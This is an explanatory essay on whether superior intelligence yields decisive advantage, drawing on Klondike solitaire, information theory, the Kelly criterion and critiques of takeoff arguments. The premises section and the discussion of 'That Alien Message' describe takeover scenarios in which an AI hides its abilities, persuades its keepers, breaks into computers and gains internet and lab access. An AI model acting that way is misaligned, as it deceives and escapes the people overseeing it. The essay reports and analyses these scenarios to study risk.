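# Does greater intelligence bring decisive advantage? Skill, chance and missing information

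## What the question means: intelligence, luck, missing information and advantage

One question in the study of artificial intelligence (AI) and its risks is whether greater intelligence brings decisive advantage, that is, how often and by how much an agent that reasons far better than people would beat them in a contest. Many arguments about advanced AI depend on the assumption that such an agent would win almost any contest. Critics answer that much of the world is partly random, that the data an agent needs are often missing, and that extra thinking helps less and less. The evidence is spread across mathematics, physics, game-playing programs, forecasting tournaments, psychology and the history of conquest, and the two sides often mean different things by "intelligence", "luck" and "advantage".

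### Intelligence, and what people confuse with it

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected the definitions that psychologists had given and reduced them to one: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals across many different environments. They then turned this into a formula. An environment, in their sense, is anything that receives an agent's actions and sends back observations and a reward, with the total reward never above 1. Write $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ for the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ for the length, in binary digits, of the shortest computer program that describes that environment. The agent's intelligence is then

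$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

The formula adds up the agent's scores in every environment a computer could describe, halving a score's weight for each extra digit the description needs. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it plays chess superbly but does nothing else. No program computes $K$ for every environment, so no one can calculate the sum exactly. The formula therefore serves as a definition and only loosely as a test.

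An agent with a high average score across environments can still do disastrously in any one of them. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, but the questioner has planned from the start to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hadn't spotted the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter still count "yes" as the intelligent answer, because it was the best bet given what the player knew. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, makes the same point about AIXI, a theoretical agent that has the highest possible average score on the formula but does not come first in every environment.

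The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, welcome the link between intelligence and performance but reject the weights, because they know of no serious ground for believing that simple environments are likelier than complex ones. They judge an agent's intelligence by how realistically it lists the ways the world might be, without ruling out live possibilities or ignoring good evidence. This disagreement affects the score a given agent gets but does little to undermine the idea that an intelligent agent is one that chooses well.

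For comparing two rivals, it is useful to define intelligence more narrowly than the formula does, as the ability to choose actions that achieve goals, given the information and resources at hand. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) shows how one could measure it. Two systems with the same accessible knowledge and computing budget each produce a ranked list of hypotheses on many tasks, and the lists are tested. The more intelligent system is the one whose hypotheses survive more often. The paper treats knowledge as whatever a system can read without running an experiment or breaking in somewhere, and control as the actions it is both able and permitted to take, so a system can gain a great deal of either without becoming more intelligent.

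Speed, memory and the number of copies are harder to separate from intelligence. Genewein and colleagues list them among the advantages of digital minds, because a program can run faster on better hardware, hold far more in working memory, and copy itself together with everything it has learned. Dominitz and Manski refuse to call any of this intelligence, arguing that a pocket calculator is not cleverer than its owner. But Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years, and to do so in a tenth of the time or less. They also allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies. A prediction that a superintelligence would win may therefore rest largely on its speed and number of copies. Bodies matter too, as the neuroscientist Kording illustrates in *Intelligence saturation* by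 imagining a baseball player with an infinitely clever brain, who would still miss some balls because they fly too far away or too fast for a human arm.

### Four ways to lose at Klondike

Klondike is the card game that most people know as Solitaire on a Windows computer. The player deals 28 cards into seven piles, with only the top card of each pile face up. The other 24 cards form a stock, and the usual rules let the player turn them over three at a time. The aim is to build each suit from ace to king. A player can lose for four quite different reasons, which are easy to see because there is no opponent.

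A player can lose by making a bad decision. In *Solitaire*, Yan, Diaconis and colleagues studied a version of solitaire in which the player sees every card from the start. Their computed strategy won about twice as many games as an expert human did. The expert also saw every card, so missing information cannot explain the difference.

The expert may have lost some games because the computation needed to win them was too long to finish. When all the cards are visible, a player could in principle find out whether a deal can be won by trying every sequence of moves, but nobody playing by hand has the time. Blake and Gent (2019), in *The Winnability of Klondike Solitaire and Many Other Patience Games*, ran this search by computer for Klondike and dozens of other solitaire games. It took about 30 years of processor time, even with a program that remembers positions it has already met, treats mirror-image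 positions as one, and skips moves when a proof shows that this is safe.

A player can also lose because they lack a fact they could have learned, such as the identity of a face-down card in ordinary Klondike. Milas (2025) reports in a thesis that a search program playing the ordinary game won 63.2% of deals when it turned over one stock card at a time. Blake and Gent found that 90.5% of deals under that rule are winnable by someone who knows where every card is. The gap of 27 percentage points doesn't cleanly measure the effect of the hidden cards, since the program surely misplayed some deals too, but better play with the same information probably wouldn't close it completely. Unlimited undo might close it. Blake and Gent point out that it lets someone playing on a computer turn a card, look at it and go back.

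The remaining factor is luck in how the cards are dealt. Under the three-card rule, 81.9% of deals are winnable by a player who knows where every card is. In the other 18.1%, no legal sequence of moves wins, so even a perfect player with full information loses.

Extra intelligence reduces some of these losses more than others. It removes bad decisions. It also shortens many computations, as the tricks in Blake and Gent's program did, but some problems have no known short cut and need more hardware or a good approximate answer. When facts are missing, intelligence can help a player work out which hidden card matters most, how likely it is to be a red queen given the cards already in view, and which move would uncover it soonest, but it cannot reveal the card itself. Sometimes even collecting more data fails, because the usual method never captures the missing facts. Dominitz and Manski call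 this a missing-data problem and give the example of people who refuse to state their income in a survey. A survey ten times as large, with the same share of refusals, would provide no more information about the refusers' incomes. Filling the gap requires another kind of data, such as tax records, or an assumption about the refusers.

Intelligence can't change which cards are dealt if the player keeps to the rules. A player who can reshuffle, choose which deals to bet on, or slip a card from one pile to another is less limited by the deal. Much of the argument about AI depends on whether real contests have rules that a clever agent must obey, which is a question about control, in Luuk's sense, as much as about intelligence.

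*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) gives a similar list of ways a machine could improve its own predictions. It can calculate more accurately, until it is perfectly accurate, and faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can gather better data, which requires dealing with the outside world. It can also start with better prior beliefs, but Benthall thinks no agent can give itself these by reasoning, so having the right ones is luck. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has made a broadly similar list of factors that limit scientific progress.

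### Chance and ignorance

Statisticians distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the thing itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the observer does not know. On the standard account, described in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), more information can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.

A game from Legg and Hutter involves both chance and missing information. Someone tosses two coins, and before they land the player guesses how many will show heads. A correct guess wins the coins. If the coins are fair, one head comes up half the time, and two heads and no heads each come up a quarter of the time. The best policy is to guess "one" every time, which is wrong on half the tosses. This is the irreducible error, the error that remains even for the best possible predictor using the given information.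 If the coins might be biased, the player also lacks information that the tosses can provide. A player who keeps count will eventually notice a strong bias and change the guess, while a less intelligent player will keep guessing "one".

If the player guesses while the coins are still in the air, a machine that films their spin and calculates quickly enough could call many tosses correctly, though the result would still be chance to the person across the table. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the same kind of case to argue that the line between missing information and chance is definite only within a given model of the situation. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a die roll is random only in a model that leaves out the microscopic detail, but fundamental physics also contains randomness that is part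 of the theory itself and that no richer model removes.

A critic who calls a domain mostly random therefore has to add "given these observations", because a new instrument may make much of the noise predictable. Someone who expects a superintelligence to predict what looks like noise has to explain how it would get the observations it needs. The machine at the table won by filming the coins, and a more intelligent one without a camera would still be wrong half the time. In chaotic systems, where tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, even excellent observations allow useful prediction only for a limited time.

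Luck and uncertainty are also different, as Klondike solitaire shows. The shuffle fixes the order of the deck before the first move, so a face-down card is uncertain only because the player can't see it. When all the cards are face up, a player can know everything about the deal, including that the shuffle has made it impossible to win.

### Returns, headroom and decisive advantage

The marginal return to intelligence is how much an outcome improves when intelligence rises slightly and everything else stays fixed. Returns diminish when each further addition of intelligence or computation improves the outcome less than the one before. In Luuk's model, an agent searches for useful hypotheses in a pool that consists almost entirely of useless ones. Its intelligence is the probability that it picks the best hypothesis available instead of picking blindly. Raising that probability from 0.1 to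 0.2 cuts the average number of tests it needs to find a useful hypothesis from about ten to about five, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 cuts the number from about 1.1 to 1.

In Luuk's simulations, an agent at level 0.9 finished between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast as an agent at 0.1, and the advantage never exceeded nine, the ratio of their levels. This ceiling comes from the model's setup, which doesn't allow for an agent that thinks of a hypothesis outside the pool. The claim that returns diminish also means little unless it specifies which outcome is measured and on what scale. The same formula gives 10 useful finds per hundred tests at 0.1, 20 at 0.2, 90 at 0.9 and 100 at 1, so each increase of 0.1 adds ten finds.

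The AI researcher François Chollet thinks the levelling-off is real and lies close to where people already are. In remarks discussed in a 2026 essay on the blog Noahpinion, he compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, where the last improvements hardly show, rather than making a tower taller. He accepts that machines will have more speed and memory, but thinks people can mostly get these from tools. The essay expresses some doubt, because people can pool what they know only through the narrow channel of conversation, whereas one machine can search a vast and diffuse body of data for patterns that no single person could take in or explain to a colleague.

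The issue between them is headroom, the distance between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. Headroom is large in Klondike with all the cards visible. If a computed strategy wins twice as often as an expert, and nobody can win more than about 82% of deals, then the expert wins well under half. There is no headroom in the two-coin game without a camera, because anyone who works out the odds plays perfectly. The best possible performance may also be out of reach for a particular technology. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that even an optimal silicon chip or neural network could fall far short of what physics allows, and that people who discuss self-improving AI sometimes tacitly assume its improvement would stop only at the limits of intelligence itself.

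A decisive strategic advantage compares an agent with everyone else, rather than with perfection as headroom does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2014 for a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, adds that whether a lead is decisive depends on the surroundings: a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

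People who argue about this often conflate three claims. The weakest is that intelligence helps, which hardly anyone denies. A stronger claim is that it helps a great deal, which is true of some tasks, such as Klondike with open cards, and false of others, depending on headroom. The strongest is that enough intelligence suffices to defeat everyone else. Benthall states this as the opening proposition of Bostrom's argument and provisionally accepts it in order to attack a later step.

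Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the next, and evidence against perfection is weaker evidence against victory than it seems. Suppose two people play the same hundred Klondike deals and the one with more wins takes a prize. Neither can win the eighteen or so hopeless deals, so those deals don't help the worse player. But the better player may still fail to win the prize if it depends on a single deal, or if the rival has an undo button or refuses to play. Luuk lists six conditions for a superintelligent agent to lead to rapid catastrophe, and most of them concern knowledge and control.

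The difference between the claims has practical consequences for AI risk. If superior intelligence alone is enough to defeat everyone, safety depends on getting a system's goals right before it becomes capable, because nobody could correct a mistake afterwards. If intelligence is a large advantage that still needs data, equipment, time and permission, people can protect themselves by withholding those things. Luuk therefore recommends limiting what AI systems may do and know before limiting how intelligent they are. Even if no AI could dominate the world, serious dangers would remain, because domination may be much harder than destruction, as the EA Forum entry notes. Whether an AI would want power at all is a separate dispute. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that it would not, because natural selection gave animals a drive to dominate and nothing comparable shapes AI. But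 a system can also do great harm while pursuing a goal that a person gave it, and the extent of that harm depends on how much advantage its intelligence brings.

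## What takeoff arguments and science fiction assume about information

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it, and people call it fast if it takes days or weeks. Those who expect a fast takeoff often expect one system to end up in control of the world. Their case goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In an early version, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the cost, and then a baby Newton for a little more money. They would educate this machine, explain its construction to it and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then advance explosively, and medicine would progress greatly.

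Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better one, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later writers, not Good, argued that it would seize power.

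### The argument in six premises

The fullest versions of the takeoff argument come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. None of these sources gives exactly this list, but their reasoning depends on at least the following premises.

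1. People can build a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual task. This was Good's starting point, and it concerns reasoning.
2. The machine designs a better machine, which designs a better one, until intelligence is far above the human level. Good treated this as pure design work. Engineers usually find out whether a design works by building and testing it, which takes equipment and produces data they didn't have before, and the computer scientist Ed Felten has objected that a machine can improve itself without setting off an explosion.
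3. The resulting mind learns how physics and human beings work from very little evidence. Yudkowsky argued for this in 2008. It looks like a claim about reasoning, but it is true only if the evidence contains the answer.
4. The machine turns its knowledge into the power to act. In Bostrom's scenario an AI hides its abilities, talks its keepers round or breaks into other computers, and prepares new technology in secret. This premise concerns access.
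5. It finishes before any government or rival can respond. A fast takeoff would help, but the outcome also depends on what the rivals own and what they notice.
6. Its goals conflict with human survival. The Singularity Institute, a research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, dismissed the idea of resentful robots as science fiction and pointed to competition for the scarce resources that people need to live. This premise concerns motive.

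If all six hold, the machine gains a decisive strategic advantage.

People who defend the argument focus mostly on how well the machine would think. But however well it thought, the premises about learning and acting would fail if it couldn't get the facts or the equipment. Even Good's remark about medicine leaves this out. A machine could read every medical paper ever written, but if nobody has given a certain drug to a patient, no paper records what it does in patients. The point is older than Good's argument. In *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby (1956) proposed machines that would surpass the brain as engines surpass muscle. An unsigned note printed with the paper warns that even a "so-called 'genius'" is subject to the laws of information.

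In *The Futility of Intelligence*, the blogger XiXiDu suggests catching hidden premises of this kind by replacing "intelligence" with "magic" in a sentence about how superhuman intelligence will use the internet to gain control of physical machinery, then checking whether the sentence has become less informative. One reader replied that the word does explain something, because saying that General Lee won his battles through intelligence rules out luck, a bigger army and better weapons as the reason. That is a good answer for a battle that is already over, but the sentence about the internet is a prediction, and it still leaves out who owns the machinery and why they would hand it over.

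Another reader in the same discussion questioned how much a better mind would gain from what it learned. The reader imagined a visitor from a world where people hold fifteen things in mind at once instead of about seven, live to 140 and stay in school until they are 45. The visitor might take over our world, or might get arrested at a rally, appear briefly in the news and be forgotten, because most of the value of knowledge lies in basics that many people here already have. Nobody in the discussion had evidence to decide between these outcomes.

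Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on comparisons than on speed of learning. In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online supplement to their book, they say that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could start a rook down against an ordinary player and probably still win, so greater skill can make up for fewer resources. But both players see the whole board, so Carlsen's skill doesn't have to make up for missing information.

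Yudkowsky and Soares accept that information has limits. They write that even aliens thousands of years ahead of us could not calculate the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. The aliens' estimate would be wrong, but we could not predict whether it was too high or too low, because they would already have thought of any correction that occurred to us. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relative efficiency and compare it to the way few investors can outguess the price of a widely traded stock. This is a much more modest premise than near-perfect knowledge, and it may be all that the argument needs about prediction. It leaves open the question of access, since someone may make guesses that nobody can improve on and still have no means of acting on them.

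### Three frames of a falling apple

The boldest claim about learning from little evidence appears in a short story, Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). It describes an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand could be an Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, one each second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People realise that the flickers are binary digits. The flickers stop after a month and a half, having transmitted 4,194,304 digits. Two more batches follow at ten-year intervals.

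Each batch turns out to be one frame of a video from a universe with different physics. Some physicists guess from the first frame that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space. They see from the second that the objects move. The third lets them calculate how the motion changes, which forces a major revision of their theory, and from the fifth frame on everything looks as they expected. The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the slow-witted aliens who send the video stand for the people who built it.

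Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used the evidence of his senses very inefficiently. He writes that a "Bayesian superintelligence, hooked up to a webcam, would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by "the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple". A Bayesian reasoner gives each hypothesis a probability and revises it as evidence arrives. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity, which replaced Newton's force between masses with the curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky adds that the machine might guess the theory from a single frame showing a bent blade of grass.

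A small calculation shows what three frames contain. Suppose the centre of the apple is 100 pixels from the top of the picture in the first frame, 112 in the second and 135 in the third. It moved 12 pixels and then 23, so its speed rose by 11 pixels per frame. For any three positions $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, the acceleration in pixels per frame squared is

$$a = y_3 - 2y_2 + y_1$$

To convert this into metres per second squared, the observer has to multiply by the width of a pixel in metres, $s$, and divide by the square of the time between frames, $T$:

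$$g = \frac{a\,s}{T^2}$$

If each pixel covers a millimetre and the camera takes 30 frames a second, the calculated acceleration is 9.9 metres per second squared, close to the true figure of 9.8 on Earth. But the positions alone don't reveal the scale or the frame rate. An apple falling on the Moon, filmed at the same scale and about 12 frames a second, would produce the same three numbers. A parabola can also be fitted to any three heights, so it would take a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration was constant.

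Choosing between Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity is far harder. Near the surface of a planet with mass $M$ and radius $R$, the relative size of general relativity's correction to Newton's theory is roughly $GM/(Rc^2)$, where $G$ is the gravitational constant and $c$ is the speed of light. For Earth, it is about 0.7 parts in a billion. For an acceleration of 11 pixels per frame squared, the correction is about eight billionths of a pixel per frame squared.

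Even a perfect camera wouldn't help the observer choose between Newton's theory and general relativity. If the apple fell faster by one part in a billion, the observer would measure a slightly higher acceleration, which Newton's theory would fit just as well by assuming a slightly heavier planet. Both theories give the three positions the same probability, so seeing them doesn't change a Bayesian's odds between the theories.

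A 2023 critique by the blogger titotal, a computational physicist, starts one step earlier, with Newton's theory of gravity. Two apples falling side by side speed up together but don't visibly move towards each other. To someone who has never heard of the Earth, this looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. The apples do attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times as hard. Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate torsion balance and a case that kept out the wind to measure such an attraction in the eighteenth century. To arrive at Newton's theory, an observer with a webcam would have to suppose that something off-screen was about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is inside an accelerating spaceship.

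The spaceship example also gives Yudkowsky some support, although titotal doesn't use it that way. Einstein built general relativity on the observation that a person in a closed room can't tell gravity from acceleration. A mind that noticed this while watching two different objects fall would have one of his main clues, but not the evidence that persuaded physicists, which titotal lists as a small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight that passes close to the Sun.

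On a fair reading, Yudkowsky doesn't need that evidence. He says that general relativity would be "under direct consideration", perhaps ranked below Newton's theory, and he notes that the mathematician Bernhard Riemann had worked out the necessary geometry before Einstein used it. A mind that could list every simple theory would include general relativity, but it could have done so before the apple fell, so the third frame contributes little. titotal accepts that the sentence can be read this way and argues against a stronger reading, in which the frames make the theory likely enough to act on. That stronger reading is false, and the weaker one, though plausible, tells us little about what a machine could do.

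Some of Yudkowsky's readers make a weaker claim. A wiki summary quoted in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* mentions only principles "on the order of Galilean gravity", meaning constant acceleration, and describes people deducing them from one or two frames. One or two frames are too few even for this, unless the observer knows that the apple started from rest or can read its speed from the blur.

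Yudkowsky's defenders reply that an image contains much more than the position of an apple. Shadows, for example, show where the light comes from. An uncompressed colour frame from a basic webcam holds more than seven million bits, while the fundamental laws of physics might fit into a kilobyte, or about eight thousand bits. titotal agrees that two frames of a slowly turning apple could be enough to infer a solid object in three-dimensional space, because marks near its centre shift further than marks near its edge. Defenders also argue that Einstein's central equation is one short line to anyone fluent in curved geometry, so a superintelligence might not find it much more complicated than Newton's.

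These replies support the weaker reading but not the stronger one. Predicting the pixels requires a description of the camera, the planet and the apple as well as the laws of physics, and that description is far longer than the laws. The shortest complete account may just be that red patches move down the screen faster and faster. Einstein had good reasons to use curved geometry, but they came from electromagnetism and the constant speed of light, and the apple shows neither. titotal also illustrated the critique with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made with software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

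A reader of *That Alien Message* proposed showing an AI a few video frames to see whether it would work out relativity. Yudkowsky answered that by the time anyone had the kind of AI he had in mind, they would either have made it safe or be as good as dead. No one has tried the experiment on such a machine. Another reader objected that the humans in the story had more information than the flickering stars gave them. They had grown up surrounded by sights, sounds and other people, and they used minds formed by that experience to study the message.

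Yudkowsky concedes that evidence sets a limit. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability. A repeated message adds nothing, and a bit that is uncorrelated with some quantity gives no information about it. He argues only that this limit is far above anything people achieve. He may well be right, and the difference matters in a contest. If one side rules out half of the remaining hypotheses with each observation and the other rules out a quarter, the first needs about 30 observations to narrow a billion hypotheses to one, and the second needs about 72. But the apple example involves uncorrelated evidence. A better mind can't choose between Newton and Einstein any faster if the observations have no bearing on the choice.

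The humans' victory in Yudkowsky's story depends on much more than the video. They persuade the aliens to connect them to the internet, where they read physics papers and learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens had. They break into computers, send orders to laboratories and pay someone to mix the vials that arrive in the post. There are many of them, and they think about 60 billion times as fast as the aliens, so three days for the aliens is half a billion years for them. The story shows how dangerous it could be to give a fast and clever system access to the internet, existing data and laboratories, but it gives little support to the idea that a clever system could succeed without them.

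### Where fictional geniuses get their facts

An author who writes about a genius chooses both the clues and the truth behind them, so the genius's deductions come out right. In *A Study in Scarlet* (1887), the first Sherlock Holmes novel, Arthur Conan Doyle has Holmes claim in a magazine article that a logician could infer "the possibility of an Atlantic or a Niagara" from a drop of water. As with relativity and the apple, the claim is only about what is possible. The drop might reveal that water flows and gathers, but it holds no trace of the rock ledge that makes Niagara a waterfall.

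Holmes has far more than a drop of water to work with when he demonstrates his method. He tells Dr Watson at their first meeting that Watson has been in Afghanistan, having noticed a medical man with a military bearing, a tanned face, pale wrists, signs of illness and a stiff left arm. He combines these clues with what he already knows about the army, the tropics and the news. A surgeon wounded in the Zulu War of 1879 might have looked much the same, so Holmes is right because Doyle wrote the story that way. In a later story, "The Copper Beeches", Holmes asks for data and complains that he can't make bricks without clay.

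Isaac Asimov paid closer attention to what his fictional genius could know. In the *Foundation* stories, which he began publishing in 1942, the mathematician Hari Seldon invents psychohistory, a science that predicts the future of whole societies. Asimov modelled it on the physics of gases, where no one can follow a single molecule but the gas as a whole behaves regularly. Seldon's information comes from the records of a galactic empire with millions of inhabited worlds. His method works only for very large populations, and only if the people in them don't know the predictions.

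Seldon's plan fails when a mutant called the Mule, who can change other people's emotions, builds an empire. Seldon couldn't have predicted from his records that one such person would be born. In *Foundation and Empire*, the Foundation's leaders gather to hear a message Seldon recorded centuries earlier, and he describes a civil war that isn't happening while the Mule's ships attack. The plan recovers because Seldon also left behind a hidden group, the Second Foundation, which watches events and corrects the course of history when it departs from the plan. So even in Asimov's invented science, prediction alone isn't enough, and someone has to keep collecting new information.

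Ted Chiang's "Understand" (1991) comes closer to the way people now imagine superintelligence. After an accident damages his brain, Leon Greco receives an experimental hormone that repairs it and then keeps raising his intelligence. He gets his facts from medical research, from databases he breaks into and from tiny signs in the bodies of the people around him, which he reads so well that he can steer what they do. Access to research and databases also matters in arguments about AI. For Greco's reading of people, the story assumes that muscles and faces reveal enough of a person's thoughts for a sufficiently clever observer to work out the rest. Greco's huge lead over ordinary people doesn't help him against his equal, Reynolds, another patient who had the same treatment and who destroys him with a single spoken word.

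Several readers of *That Alien Message* were reminded of Stanisław Lem's novel *His Master's Voice* (1968), which starts from nearly the same situation. Scientists on a secret American project study a stream of neutrinos from space that seems to carry a message. They use part of it as a recipe for a strange substance, but they never find out what the message says, who sent it, or whether it is a message at all. In Yudkowsky's story, a second frame lets people test their theories about the message. Lem's scientists have only one repeating signal, and another copy of it can help remove noise but can't test a theory about what it means. The narrator, the mathematician Peter Hogarth, suspects that each expert's interpretation of the signal mainly reflects ideas he already had.

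Lem's scientists are brilliant, though less so than Yudkowsky's, but the difference in outcome is due at least as much to the messages they receive. Yudkowsky's aliens send simple pictures in a regular format, then send more of them, and eventually try to teach their audience the word for "rock". Lem's senders, if they exist, offer no such help. Neither story is evidence about real minds, but they show how easily an author can determine whether intelligence succeeds by choosing what the signal contains.

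Popular films tend to err in the other direction, by making clever characters stupid. Yudkowsky and Soares mention Ultron, the AI villain in a 2015 *Avengers* film, who tries to wipe out humanity by lifting a city into the air and dropping it. In December 2024 they asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether Ultron could have done better, and it gave a long list of more effective methods. They conclude that if an audience can see the flaw in a plan, a dangerous AI would see it too. That is a sensible rule about reasoning, but which of the better plans such an AI could carry out would also depend on the materials it had.

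### Limits that people may be nowhere near

Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, takes a position between the story of the apple and the view that uncertainty makes extra intelligence useless. He accepts the sceptics' argument that noise builds up over time, so predicting further ahead can require exponentially more measurement and computation. He also agrees that no AI could make a single plan for conquering the world that allowed for every contingency, and thinks people are right to reject the godlike masterminds of fiction. But he argues that a limit on prediction is no reason to think people are close to reaching it.

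He draws on research into human experts, who often act well on incomplete information. One of his examples is a fire lieutenant who led a crew into a house to put out a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the room was too hot for a fire of that size, and it was strangely quiet. The lieutenant didn't know that the fire was in the basement, or even that the house had one, but he felt that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Moments later the floor collapsed. He knew from experience what a kitchen fire should be like, and the mismatch was enough for him to act without working out the cause.

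Sotala thinks an AI could take this kind of skill much further. When people imagine how a situation will develop, they seem to manage about three causes and six steps, probably because they can't hold more in mind. He describes a professor who forecast how Poland's economy would respond to market reforms using only inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. The forecast was largely right, but the government was more cautious about closing unproductive plants than it had said it would be. An AI could keep many more factors in one model and add the government's caution once it had seen the error. This would have improved its next forecast, but the AI still wouldn't have known about the caution when it made the first one.

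His main reason for expecting a large gap between people and the limit is that biology constrains human intelligence. The birth canal restricts the size of a baby's head, the brain uses a lot of energy, and nerve signals are slow. These constraints are unrelated to how much a better mind could learn from the same evidence, so it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of intelligence ran out just where human biology stops. This argument makes it unlikely that people are exactly at the limit, but it doesn't show how much room for improvement there is in any particular field. In some fields there may be none, as in the game of guessing two fair coins.

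Sotala is more optimistic than titotal about how much a machine could learn without running its own experiments. Chess players improve by studying published games and guessing each move before they look it up, and an AI could learn from records of human conversation online in the same way. He expects mathematics and software security to need little contact with the outside world, and AI has since become very strong in both. He says physics would probably need new experiments. An ambitious AI could therefore begin with the subjects it can learn from existing material and rely on those.

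Sotala compares such an AI to an expert at a board game, who can't work out a winning strategy before the first move but wins by adjusting to the position better than a novice. This comparison fits a contest better than the image of a master plan does, because the AI could win by responding to surprises faster and more skilfully than its opponents, provided it survived its early mistakes and kept receiving information about what was happening. By the time anyone builds a general AI, however, many narrower systems will already exist, and people could use some of them to detect it and fight back. He leaves this complication for others to work out.

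## Mathematical limits on what can be learned from given evidence

Yudkowsky and titotal agree that evidence limits what any mind can learn, but they disagree about how much a mind could learn from a few frames of video. For simpler problems, mathematicians can calculate the limit exactly. The calculation depends on whether the evidence is noisy, too scarce, or missing the cases that matter.

### Noisy evidence

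Claude Shannon, the American engineer who founded information theory in 1948, measured uncertainty in bits. If an event has probability $p$, the uncertainty about whether it will happen is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Shannon's entropy measures uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit for a toss of a fair coin and 0 for a coin with two heads. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time it is 0.971 bits, so knowing about the bias removes only 0.029 bits of uncertainty from each toss. Someone who knows the bias and always guesses heads is still wrong 40% of the time, and if nothing else can be known about the tosses, that 40% is the irreducible error.

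Write $X$ for a fact that an observer wants to know and $Y$ for the evidence. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits by which the evidence reduces uncertainty about the fact, on average. Let $Z$ be whatever the observer concludes from the evidence, by any method at all. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

By the data-processing inequality, no amount of thinking about a piece of evidence can make it more informative about a fact than it already was. Yao Xie summarises this in lecture notes for engineering students: "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference".

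The inequality is easy to misapply because $Y$ has to include everything the observer already knows. A dermatologist and a plumber who look at the same photograph of a rash have different evidence, since the dermatologist remembers thousands of other rashes. For an AI system that has read most of the world's medical literature, that reading is part of the evidence too. The limit applies to all the evidence an observer has, and it is higher for a rival who has more.

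John Kelly of Bell Labs worked out what a small amount of information is worth to someone who can act on it. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), he imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before anyone else hears them. The teams are equally matched, so the gambler can bet at even money, winning a dollar for each dollar staked. If the wire is always right, the gambler bets everything on each game and doubles the money every time.

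Suppose instead that the wire is right with probability $p$. Betting everything still gives the highest average result, but the average is misleading. At $p = 0.6$ the gambler's expected fortune after 20 bets is 38 times the starting sum, although the chance of having any money left by then is about 1 in 27,000. Kelly therefore had the gambler bet a fixed fraction $f$ of the current fortune. A win multiplies the fortune by $1+f$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-f$. Over a long run of bets, the average number of doublings per bet settles down to

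$$G(f) = p\log_2(1+f) + (1-p)\log_2(1-f)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $p/(1+f) = (1-p)/(1-f)$, so the best fraction is $f = 2p-1$. Then $1+f = 2p$ and $1-f = 2(1-p)$, and substituting these gives

$$G_{\max} = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) = 1 - H(p)$$

The fastest rate at which the gambler can grow rich equals the rate at which the wire supplies information about the games, measured in bits per game. By the data-processing inequality, no analysis of the wire's messages can raise this limit.

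| Chance of winning | Best fraction to bet | Growth per bet, in bits | Bets needed to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2% | 0.0003 | about 3,500 |
| 55% | 10% | 0.007 | about 138 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.029 | about 34 |
| 70% | 40% | 0.119 | about 8 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.531 | about 2 |

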